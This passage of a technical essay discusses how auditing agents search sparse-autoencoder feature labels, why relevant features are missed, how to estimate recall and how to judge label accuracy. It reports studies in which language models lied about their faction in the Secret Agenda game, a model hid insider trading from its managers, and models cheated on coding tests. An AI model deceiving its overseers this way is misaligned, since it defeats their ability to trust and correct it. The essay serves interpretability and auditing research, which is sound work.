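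Furnas and colleagues studied people, so their figures may not carry over to label search. Matches may be more likely in label search because the agent and the labelling model are both language models and may have learned similar wording. Labels also contain several words, and embedding search doesn't require any of them to match. But Furnas's participants were naming the same thing, and the agent and the labelling model often aren't. The agent's queries come from a hypothesis about the target's behaviour, while the labels are based on only a few passages from a general text collection.

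### Why a relevant feature doesn't come up

**The label describes surface content.** A labelling model describes what its example texts have in common, which may be their topic or format. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a post about using features to compare sets of texts, researchers had a model rewrite 500 chatbot responses in thirteen different tones and looked for features that became more frequent. For the "organized" tone, the top feature had the label "Question and answer transition points in educational content". For "funny", it was "Young adult recreational and social activities".

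A search for "organised writing" would probably miss the question-and-answer feature. Its label may still be accurate, because the feature could respond to a format that often comes with organised writing. Similarly, the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" shares no word with "cheating", though such a feature could matter when auditing a model that cheats on coding tests.

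**The concept is split across many narrow features.** Templeton and colleagues list the five features that activate most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One is for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases about the Golden Gate, one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A search for "Golden Gate Bridge" might return some of these but rank the landmark feature too low to appear.

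One demonstration by Li and colleagues shows how an agent might find more of the features that a concept is split across. A user searched for "superhero" and found a feature labeled "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The user then looked for other features that were active on names such as Superman and Batman, and found one for characters from entertainment franchises. It was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules.

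**The label is too general.** *SAEExplainer (2026)* describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Its existing label was "third-person singular verbs". "Hates" is such a verb, but texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature. An agent searching for film titles would be unlikely to find this feature, because the label doesn't mention them. Another feature had a label about web development instructions, and texts written from that label did not activate it either.

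**The feature has no label**, usually because nothing in the labelling corpus activated it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory (2026)* reports that about 1% of 131,072 features never became active on 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. The share depends partly on the threshold for counting a feature as active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow (2026)*, researchers sampled 2,000 features from the language model Apertus-8B to get 250 that were active enough, but needed to sample only 300 from the much smaller Pythia-160M.

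A query may also miss a feature because someone removed its label. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest the other 4,015 labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. An audit is especially likely to need such features. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's SAE and labels for the same layer of the same model, so their agents may have been missing the same labels.

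**The dictionary has no such feature.** *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees that an SAE's features form a complete list of the model's concepts. A likely example is the SAE in Anthropic's auditing game that was trained without the synthetic documents. When the feature is missing, the agent needs another SAE or another kind of tool.

To tell these causes apart, the agent can run the target on a text that clearly expresses the concept and look at the active features. If a relevant feature is active but has an odd label, the query missed it because of the wording. If the feature has no label, the database is missing its description. If no relevant feature is active on any of several different texts, the dictionary may not contain one, although the agent could also have chosen unsuitable texts or the wrong layer.

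### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies change the query, and others change what the search can match:

| Remedy | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and narrower terms | The label uses other words, or the concept is split | More results to judge, with many duplicates |
| Describing the situation | The label describes surface content | Many features for harmless cases of the same situation |
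| Writing a hypothetical label | The query is vague, or labels have a style of their own | An extra model call, and a guess that may narrow the search |
| Indexing example texts | The label is too general or wrong | More storage, and matches on incidental words |
| Relabelling | The label is missing, too general or based on unsuitable texts | Model fees and a suitable corpus |
| A larger $k$ | Relevant labels fall just below the cut-off | More labels to read and more chances to believe a wrong one |

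#### Changing the query

The simplest remedy is to search for synonyms too, so an agent looking for deception can also try "lying", "concealment" and "misleading statements". When a concept is split across several features, narrower terms such as "false product claims" or "fake references" can find the ones that rank low for the general word. If each of six queries returns 25 labels, the agent has up to 150 to judge.

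The agent can merge the lists by rank. One method, which Jiang and colleagues used to combine document searches, adds $1/(c + r)$ to an item's score for each list in which it appears, where $r$ is its rank in that list and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 60, a label that is fifth in two lists scores 0.031, while a label that is first in only one scores 0.016. The method favours labels that several queries return. A feature with an unusual label may appear in only one list and so rank low, so the agent should read the whole merged list when it needs high search recall.

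Describing the situation in a query is useful when the agent suspects bad behaviour such as cheating. Few passages in a general text collection explicitly mention cheating, so few labels are likely to contain that word. An agent investigating cheating on coding tests can instead search for details that would accompany it, such as unit tests, expected outputs or hard-coded values. Most of the results will be about ordinary programming, and the agent has to guess what the behaviour looks like, which is difficult early in an investigation.

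Jiang and colleagues gave a language model a similar task when they built competing methods for document search. They asked it to write short phrases that might appear in a text with a given property, and told it not to repeat the query. For the property of getting stuck in a repetitive loop, one phrase was "The sky is blue" repeated several times. Such a phrase is better for searching texts than for searching labels, because a label would describe the repetition instead of showing it.

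When searching labels, the agent can write the label that a relevant feature would probably have and use it as the query. *ConceptViz* uses a similar method. When a user entered "plant", GPT-4o suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". More labels had high similarity to the new query, but that does not show that it found more relevant features. Many labels begin with phrases such as "words related to", so the scores may have risen partly because the new query was worded like a label.

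The suggestion also settled what "plant" meant. Li and colleagues note that people struggle to write queries for words with several meanings, such as "interest", and get results that are too broad or too narrow. The chosen feature was labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics", but the user found that it was also active on a text in which "plant" meant a factory. A search for industrial sites might have missed the feature.

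Once the agent has found one relevant feature, it can search for others near it. Goodfire's `neighbors` function takes a feature or group of features and returns the ten nearest by default. This can help when a concept is split across several features, but the neighbours of an irrelevant feature will probably be irrelevant too.

An agent can increase $k$ without having a new idea for a query. A thousand labels of 15 tokens each come to about 15,000 tokens, which a language model can read at once. A second model can also shorten the list. Jiang and colleagues retrieved candidate features by embedding similarity, then had a language model select the relevant ones and put them in order. The second model cannot add features that the search missed, and because it reads only the labels, it may reject a relevant feature whose label is misleading.

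#### Changing the database

A database can let the agent search the example texts as well as the labels. A query about film titles could then find the "Hates" feature despite its label. But with ten passages for each of 100,000 features, the index would have a million extra entries. Passages also contain text unrelated to why a feature is active. A search for "law" could return a feature that responds to dates, just because one of its passages is about the Magna Carta.

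A database can also list the tokens on which each feature is most active, which takes less compute, requires no labelling model and works well with keyword search. *Representational Effective Theory* uses the five distinct tokens with the highest activations as each feature's label. Such a list would show that a feature responds to "Hates", though probably not that it does so in film titles.

Relabelling a feature can correct its description. Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for every feature using passages from the Pile and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. With the new labels, document search improved on datasets similar to these two. This suggests that labels based on chatbot conversations would help an agent audit a chatbot, although the experiment didn't measure whether searches found more of the relevant features.

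The cost of labelling features depends on the model that writes the labels. The research group EleutherAI gave an early estimate of $1,300 to label 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1, and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent can save money by relabelling only the features that are active on texts relevant to the audit.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labelling model with posts that users had already tagged on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with tags such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They then compared the predictions with the users' tags.

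To match a tag well, a feature must be active on most posts with that tag and on few others. If it meets only one of these conditions, Jørgensen and Hansen expect it to represent a broader or narrower category than the tag, or something close to it in meaning. An agent could search the resulting labels by choosing from the list of tags, which would remove much of the vocabulary problem. But the researchers kept only the 50 best matches from each run, after other filters, and ignored tags with fewer than 50 uses. The method also can't label a behaviour that nobody has tagged.

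*SAEVerbalizer (2026)* describes a model that labels a feature from its direction in the SAE, without using texts that activate the feature. In principle, this could provide labels for features that were never active in the corpus, but those labels would be hard to check without finding a text that activates the feature.

### The closest evidence on label search

No published study appears to have directly measured the recall of label search. Researchers would have to identify every relevant feature in a database for a set of queries, then count how many a search returns. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used label search as one step in finding documents.

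They used six datasets of 10,000 texts each, including chatbot responses, biology abstracts and short stories. For each dataset, they wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties of the texts, such as whether a model expresses empathy. Their system found features whose labels resembled the query and ranked the texts by a weighted sum of those features' activations. A language model judged which texts had the property.

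The researchers measured success by mean average precision, which is the mean of every query's average precision. For each relevant text in a query's ranked results, they calculated the share of results up to and including that text that were relevant. The average of these shares is the query's average precision. If the only three relevant texts are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the average precision is 0.87.

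| Texts | Search through feature labels | Embedding search with example phrases | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.361 | 0.412 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.418 | 0.373 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.409 | 0.333 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.468 | 0.406 | 0.496 |

The combination did best on five of the six datasets. The two methods returned rather different documents, so each could find some that the other missed. Combining label search with activation retrieval could help in the same way, since they also find features by different means.

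Jiang and colleagues also tested how much weight to give the closest label. Performance was poor on every dataset when almost all the weight went to a single feature, which they attribute to labels being "fine-grained and imprecise". Performance also fell slightly when they removed the language model that selected relevant features, so similarity between label and query was usable but not ideal.

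These scores don't measure search recall, because several features may respond to the same property and the system can rank the right documents after finding only a few of them. For the query about repetitive loops, the top three features all had labels that described the model as stuck in a loop. If the search had missed two of them, the document ranking might have changed very little, but an auditor who wanted to know all the features involved would have found only one of the three.

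### How searchers overestimate their recall

Searchers see only the results their queries return, so they can misjudge how much they have missed. Blair and Maron (1985) showed this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, a study of about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and they had the search staff revise the queries until the lawyers believed they had reached that level.

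On average, about 79% of the documents the lawyers retrieved were relevant, but they had found only about 20% of the relevant documents in the collection. This was partly because they searched for words like "accident", while some of the documents called it an "event" or a "difficulty". Getting mostly relevant results with one set of words didn't show them that they were missing documents that used different ones.

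This study tested people using keyword search on long documents, not language models, embeddings or feature labels. But an agent is in a similar position when it searches for "deception" and gets a page of labels about lying. The search seems to have worked, and nothing on the page suggests that it missed a feature for reassuring customers.

### Estimating what a search missed

In an invented example, a database has 100,000 features, 40 of them relevant to the audit. A query returns 25 features, 12 of them relevant. The precision of this search, the share of its results that are relevant, is 12/25, or 48%. Its search recall, the share of all relevant features that it returns, is 12/40, or 30%. The agent can work out the precision by examining the 25 results, but it can't work out the search recall because it doesn't know that there are 40 relevant features.

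#### Random samples

The agent could inspect a random sample of the 99,975 features that the search did not return. Only 28 of these are missed features, so a sample of 500 would contain 0.14 of them on average and would have about an 87% chance of containing none.

Finding none says little about how many there are. If a share $p$ of the unreturned features is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

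$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 500$, up to 0.6% of the unreturned features, or about 600, could be relevant at the 95% confidence level. If 600 were, the search's recall would be only 2%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 28, the agent would have to inspect about 10,000 features.

Sampling where relevant features are likely to be is more useful than sampling at random. Blair and Maron did this with their documents, because a random sample of the whole collection would have contained too few relevant ones. Similarly, an agent can inspect the labels just below the cut-off. Suppose it reads the next 100 and finds nine relevant features in addition to the 12 from the first search. There are then at least 21 in total, so the first search found at most 12/21, or 57%, of them. This is an upper limit on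 search recall because there may be other relevant features much further down.

In either kind of sample, the agent should judge relevance from the features' example texts and not just their labels. Otherwise it will overlook the same misleadingly labelled features that the search missed.

#### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two searches for features. If the first finds $n_1$ relevant features, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ are in both, the estimate of the total is

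$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the invented example, label search found 12 relevant features. Suppose activation retrieval finds 20, including six of those 12. It found half of the features known from label search. If it also found half of all relevant features, there must be 40 in total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 20}{6} = 40$$

The two searches together found 26 different features, so an estimated 14 are still missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of eight would have given an estimated total of 30 features, and an overlap of four would have given 60.

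The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a feature found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. This is usually false. A feature that responds strongly and clearly to one concept tends to get a clear label, which helps label search find it, and to rank high on a text about that concept, which helps activation retrieval find it. The same agent also writes the query and chooses the text, so a mistaken idea about the behaviour affects both searches. If the agent then judges the results by their labels, it will discard relevant features with bad labels from both lists.

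Suppose that 20 of the 40 relevant features are easy for both searches and the other 20 are hard:

| | Easy features | Hard features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by label search | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Found by activation retrieval | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Expected overlap | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |

Each search finds the same number of features as before, and within each group the searches are independent. But both searches are more likely to find easy features, so the expected overlap is now 8.4, and the estimate falls to 12 × 20 / 8.4, or about 29. The agent would conclude that it had found nearly all the relevant features when many were still missing.

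Features that neither search can reach, such as unlabeled features that aren't active on any text the agent has chosen, lower the estimate further. But the estimate will be too high if label search mostly finds topic features and activation retrieval mostly finds format features, because the two sets will then overlap less than they would by chance. In most audits, though, the estimate is best read as a rough lower limit. The agent can make the two searches less dependent on each other by choosing texts without reference to its query, for instance by randomly sampling the target's replies in the setting under investigation.

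#### Testing coverage with a classifier

Counting missed features gives each one equal weight. A different test could be based on a method Baker developed for an image generator. He ranks features by how much larger their share of the SAE's total activation is in the parts of images that show a concept, such as horses, than in the parts that show other concepts. He then looks for the fewest top-ranked features a simple classifier needs to recognise the concept with 95% of the accuracy it has with the whole dictionary.

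An agent could compare classifiers in the same way on texts with and without the behaviour. If a classifier that uses the 12 features from label search does much worse than one that uses the whole dictionary, the search has missed important features. If the two do about equally well, the missing features add little to recognising these texts, though the search may still have missed 28 of them. If both do badly while a classifier on the model's raw activations does well, the dictionary probably represents the concept poorly.

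The agent needs texts it has already sorted correctly, and the classifiers will use any difference between the groups. If all the texts with cheating are in Python and none of the others are, features for Python will be enough to tell them apart.

### Searching for a known feature

The agent can also test its search on features it already knows exist. It first finds a feature by activation retrieval and works out from the example texts what the feature responds to. Then a second copy of the agent, which has not seen the label or the feature's number, receives a description of the concept and writes a query. The search passes if the feature is in the top $k$ results, and the share of passes over many features is an estimate of search recall for features of that kind.

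*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that search for features by activation. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, and had to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features were most active, but it had no labels to search and no internet access. The researchers compared its choice with a reference feature that experts had selected from Neuronpedia.

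One score compared how high the two features ranked in the whole dictionary on texts about the concept:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the average rank of the agent's feature and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is that of the reference feature. An agent whose feature ranks fifth when the reference ranks third gets 75 points. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 75.35, so even agents that didn't depend on labels usually chose features less prominent than the reference.

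The same tasks could test label search if the agent had a label-search tool instead. But with only 20 features, the result would be imprecise. If the search found 12 of them, its recall on similar features could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

The choice of known features also affects the result. Some of the reference features in *SAEScientist-Bench* are public examples on Neuronpedia, such as the one for cats. People are more likely to notice and share a feature with a clear label, so a search that finds these easily may do much worse on features for hidden behaviour. It is therefore better to select test features by their activations on texts like those in the audit, before anyone has searched for them by label, and to include some with weak activations or strange labels.

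## Judging whether a label is accurate

After a search returns a feature, the agent has to decide how much to trust its label. A label implies that the feature is active on one kind of text and inactive on everything else, so it can be wrong in two ways. Label precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. Feature sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature.

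Suppose an invented feature is active on 100 passages in a corpus, 95 of which are complaints about late deliveries. Here is how three possible labels for it would do:

| Invented label | Activating passages that fit | All passages in the corpus that fit | Label precision | Feature sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "complaints about late deliveries" | 95 | 100 | 95% | 95% |
| "customer complaints" | 98 | 1,000 | 98% | 9.8% |
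| "complaints about late flower deliveries" | 19 | 20 | 19% | 95% |

The label "customer complaints" is too broad. An agent that reads the feature's example texts won't notice, because nearly all of them are customer complaints. It can find the error only by testing other complaints and seeing that the feature doesn't activate. The label about flowers is too narrow. An agent can learn this from the example texts, but only if they include more than the strongest activations. If flower deliveries activate the feature most, the top ten passages may all be about flowers.

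A feature can also respond to several unrelated things, like the one that Paulo and colleagues found for buffers, "buff" and Buffy. A label that names only one of these meanings is too narrow, and one that tries to cover them all may be too vague to use. The example texts for such a feature fall into groups with nothing in common, but this is easy to miss when the examples come from a single source. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that different text collections can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature.

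### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Low sensitivity can come from the label or from the feature itself. To separate the two causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the feature and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate it.

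Their most detailed results are for an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. An agent that read only the example texts would have had little reason to doubt any of these features.

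The new passages could have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. People judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra if algebra has its own feature. "Mathematics" is then a reasonable summary of the texts that activate the feature, but texts that don't activate it may also be about mathematics.

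Labels in a real database are probably less accurate than these averages suggest. Tian and colleagues kept only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and still active when they cut the text down to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAEs. It would probably also have removed a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour, or one that depends on a long conversation.

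The experiment also gave some limited evidence about labels. In early trials, the researchers added each feature's automated description to the instructions for writing new passages, and the passages became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, the researchers attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise.

Sensitivity matters most when a feature is inactive. Suppose an agent thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being a lie. A feature that is active on 5% of honest answers is inactive on this one. If the feature is active on 90% of lies, the chance that the answer is a lie drops to about 10%. If it is active on only 20% of lies, the chance drops only to 46%. An agent that reports "no deception features were active" has therefore reported very little unless it knows how often those features are active on lies.

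### Labels written from inputs and from outputs

Most databases label a feature by the texts that activate it, but a feature also affects what the model writes next. In the main example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and raising its activation makes the model write about war. Neither the inputs nor the outputs alone describe the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An agent that saw only a label about business competition would not expect the feature to make the model write about war.

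The researchers compared ordinary labels with two kinds of output-centric labels, which describe a feature by its effects. For the first kind, they gave a labelling model the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes or suppresses, as calculated from the weights of the model being studied. For the second, they raised the feature's activation while the studied model ran on 32 random prompts, then gave the labelling model the tokens whose scores changed most. The ordinary labels came largely from Neuronpedia and Transluce, so the comparison covers labels that an auditing agent might use.

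Each label had to pass two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the target wrote one set of texts with the feature's activation raised and two more sets, each with a randomly chosen feature raised instead. A second model read all three sets and had to pick the one that matched the label, with a one in three chance of guessing right.

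Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test and output-centric labels on the output test, sometimes by 15% to 30%. Labels that combined the methods generally did best on both. Even so, the best scores on the output test were only about 66% for features in the main stream of activations that runs between layers and 45% to 50% for features in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers point out that the output test is noisy, and some features may be hard to steer.

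A label can pass the input test even if it is far too broad. If only one of the five sentences activates the feature, their average activation is still above zero, so the label passes as long as the other set of five doesn't activate it at all. Passing therefore shows that the label is related to the feature, but not that its scope is right.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read two descriptions each for 100 features, one based on inputs and one on the promoted tokens. They considered descriptions that had passed both tests:

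| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| About different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature's input description was "References to political events and milestones", while its promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months. Perhaps the feature helps the model give the date of a political event. An agent investigating political bias would waste time on this feature if it trusted the input description, but it would quickly see the problem if it checked the promoted tokens.

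Output-centric labels can also describe features that have no known activating texts. The researchers took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia had recorded as never active, and wrote prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. But in 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker, which shows that the feature can be active but gives little indication of when it would be active in a conversation.

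These labels can describe only effects that show up as words, so they may fail for a feature that tracks the position of a token in the text. The calculation from the weights also worked worse for features in early layers, whose effects pass through much more of the model before they reach the output.

### "Deception" as a topic and as an act

An auditor usually wants to know whether the target model does something, such as lie, but a label usually describes what a text is about. A feature that is active on text about lying may not be active when the model lies, and the features that are active then may not respond to the word "lying".

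Suppose that a shop's chatbot has instructions listing two faults in a kettle. The table compares an imagined feature for the topic of lying with an imagined feature for the act:

| What the target writes | Topic feature | Act feature |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a crime novel whose villain lies to the police | Active | Inactive |
| "This kettle has no known faults" | Inactive | Active |
| "I would never lie to you about a kettle", after the sentence above | Active | Active |
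| A correct description of the kettle's lid | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the top two rows distinguish the features. An agent that tests a "deception" feature on the third text will find the feature active and may conclude that it detects lies.

The way databases get their labels makes this confusion likely. A labelling model can tell from a short passage that the text is about lying, but it usually can't tell whether the writer of "This kettle has no known faults" knew the claim was false. If the target had a feature for its own lies that was active on such passages, the labelling model would probably call it something like "product descriptions" or "reassuring statements". A search for "deception" would then return the feature for text about lying and miss the one the auditor needs.

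The safest comparison is between a true and a false use of the same sentence. The agent can put the sentence about the kettle in one conversation where the instructions list faults and another where they list none. A feature for the topic should be about equally active in both, while a feature for the act should be active only where the sentence is false. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions also differ, and a feature that responds to mentions of faults might stay active during the answer.

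### Lying in the Secret Agenda game

In 2025, an independent group of researchers tested whether features labelled as deception are active when a model lies. They used Secret Agenda, a game with five players in two factions. One player is the secret leader of the smaller faction, which wins immediately if the other players elect this leader president within ten rounds.

The model under test played the leader. It received a prewritten record of five rounds and had to give a speech as the candidate in the sixth. The other players had just asked it directly which faction it belonged to. The rules forbade lying in speeches but made clear that nobody would enforce this, and the researchers prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win. They counted an answer as a lie if the model misstated its faction.

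The researchers tried the game on 38 models and found lying in every model family. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials. The researchers note that most models had too few trials for statistical significance, and that they lost some records when an online service closed. The rates are also weak evidence of how often models lie unprompted, since the instructions pushed them towards winning at any cost.

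The researchers searched the feature labels of a Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 16,000 features, for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They ran the search themselves, but an auditing agent would run the same kind of search. They then checked the matching features on lies from the game, and on answers from earlier research in which a model acting as a stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers. The features rarely became active, even on obvious lies.

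The group also steered more than 100 features by hand in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, including some with labels about deception, scheming, identity and concealing a secret agenda. Goodfire's scale runs from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which activates it as strongly as possible. To keep political associations out of the test, the researchers renamed the factions snails and slugs.

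If the labels had described what makes the model lie, suppressing these features should have made it more honest. It generally went on lying, though sometimes in a different form, or its answers broke down. With a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both ends of the scale. The researchers found three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features completely at the same time occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence.
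- Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Raising a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

An auditor could not have picked out these exceptions in advance from their labels. Someone looking for ways to make the model confess would have been unlikely to start with a feature about articles and linking words.

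In a separate analysis, the researchers used no feature labels. They classified answers to an insider-trading task as deceptive or compliant by fixed rules, then examined the SAE activations as a whole. The two classes showed different patterns in heatmaps and in t-SNE plots, which place answers with similar activations close together. Across all the experiments, the researchers used SAEs for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as well as Gemma Scope.

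### Why the deception features failed

The group concluded that methods relying on automatic labels fail to detect or control deception. That is one possible reading, but several different faults would have produced much the same results:

| Possible fault | What would have happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | The features respond to something other than deception | Read texts from the whole range of each feature's activations |
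| The labels name a topic | The features are active on talk of lying, including the rules of the game, whether or not the model lies | Have the model make the same statement when it is true and when it is false |
| The search missed the right features | Features for lying exist under other labels | Retrieve features by activation, without looking at labels |
| The dictionary has no such feature | No feature separates true statements from false ones, though the model's raw activations do | Train a classifier on the raw activations and another on the SAE's |
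| The steering method failed | Other features carry the same information, or the change was too weak or too disruptive | Steer groups of features and check that each change has its intended effect |

The game allows a good test of the topic explanation, because "I am a Liberal" is a lie when the secret leader says it but true when an ordinary member of the larger faction does. Comparing the two cases would have kept the wording fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that their work needs more control conditions. The prompt is also full of talk about lying, so a working topic feature should be active there even if it stays off during the speech.

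The result from the insider-trading task is some evidence against the dictionary explanation, because the SAE's activations seem to contain information that separates the two kinds of answer. But that was a different task, and the answers probably also differed in wording, because a model that hides a trade has different things to report from one that complies with the rules. A clear gap on a map doesn't show which difference caused it or how often a classifier would be right about new answers.

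Missing labels could explain part of the steering result, because the features with the most influence on lying may have been unlabelled in Goodfire's SAE. The Secret Agenda raises another possibility, that features for strategic deception are so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks the model's play. In that case, some of the broken answers came from suppressing features that did contribute to the lies.

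The experiments show that features found by searching labels for "deception" can stay inactive while a model lies. An auditing agent that used these features as a lie detector would have wrongly concluded that the model was honest, whichever of the five faults was to blame. But the experiments don't establish that automatic labels are generally wrong.

### Texts written to break a label

Researchers have also attributed reasoning to single features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such claims by trying to disprove them. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity was most elevated on written-out reasoning compared with ordinary web text. Several earlier studies had found "reasoning features" through this kind of comparison, which doesn't rely on database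 labels.

They then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few, typically three, into ordinary 64-token passages. If a feature detects reasoning, a stray "First" or "Wait" should make little difference. In the 14 main combinations, which covered two Gemma 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active. The increase was large for 23% to 66% of them. Two older Gemma 2 models showed much smaller effects.

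Features that passed this test went on to a harder one, with up to 20 features from each combination. Gemini 3 Pro studied a feature's top tokens and example texts, guessed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of text to break the claim that it detects reasoning:

- A false positive is a text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than half of its highest level on the reasoning texts.
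- A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning text that keeps the meaning but leaves the feature at less than 5% of that level.

Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had at least three successful examples of each. Based on all the results, it classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and, with high confidence, classified 236 as detecting something else. The result was the same for another 117 features from three other models.

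One feature was active on reasoning about how to share 17 sweets between two children. Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects first-person planning, in phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". The feature was also active on a description of setting an alarm clock written in that style, but inactive on a paraphrase that solved the sweets problem without using "I". Another feature responded to the word "to" in phrases expressing purpose or necessity, and a recipe for chocolate cake activated it.

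Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might pick up such cues instead of the behaviour. In their model, an activation has two parts. One is a cue of size $a$ in a single direction, such as the word "wait". The other has typical size $b$ and represents the many ways of wording the same reasoning, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The penalty $\lambda$ that makes an SAE sparse takes $\lambda/2$ off every coefficient and removes those that are smaller than this. The expected share of the spread-out part that survives, measured by squared size, is at most

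$$\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For instance, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let there be 100 other directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The coefficients in the other directions are typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, so nearly all of them disappear, and at most 1.4% of that part survives. The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own apart from the cue. If it had one, the SAE could keep that as well.

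The counts of false positives and false negatives don't measure how often a feature misfires on ordinary text, because Gemini was searching for failures. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind. If a feature missed just 10% of paraphrases, 50 independent attempts would produce three or more false negatives about 89% of the time, so even a fairly good feature would usually fail by that standard.

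Most of the features broke much sooner, though. Of the 153 features for which the researchers report the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two, which allows only ten attempts of each kind. A feature that missed 10% of random paraphrases would have only a 7% chance of failing at least three times in ten attempts. The features were therefore quite easy to break for a model that could target its attempts.

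Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The text about the alarm clock includes working out which button changes the hour, and many people would call that reasoning. Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, so a mistaken idea of what counts as reasoning would affect every step. The study's conclusions apply only to single features chosen in this way. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that a model represents reasoning across many features at once, or that a feature responds to a mixture of cues and reasoning.

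The way the texts vary is the most useful part for an auditing agent. Gemini removed the behaviour while keeping the suspected cue, then did the reverse. An agent could likewise test a feature labelled "deception" on an honest text about fraud and on a lie that contains no words about lying.

### How accurate a label needs to be

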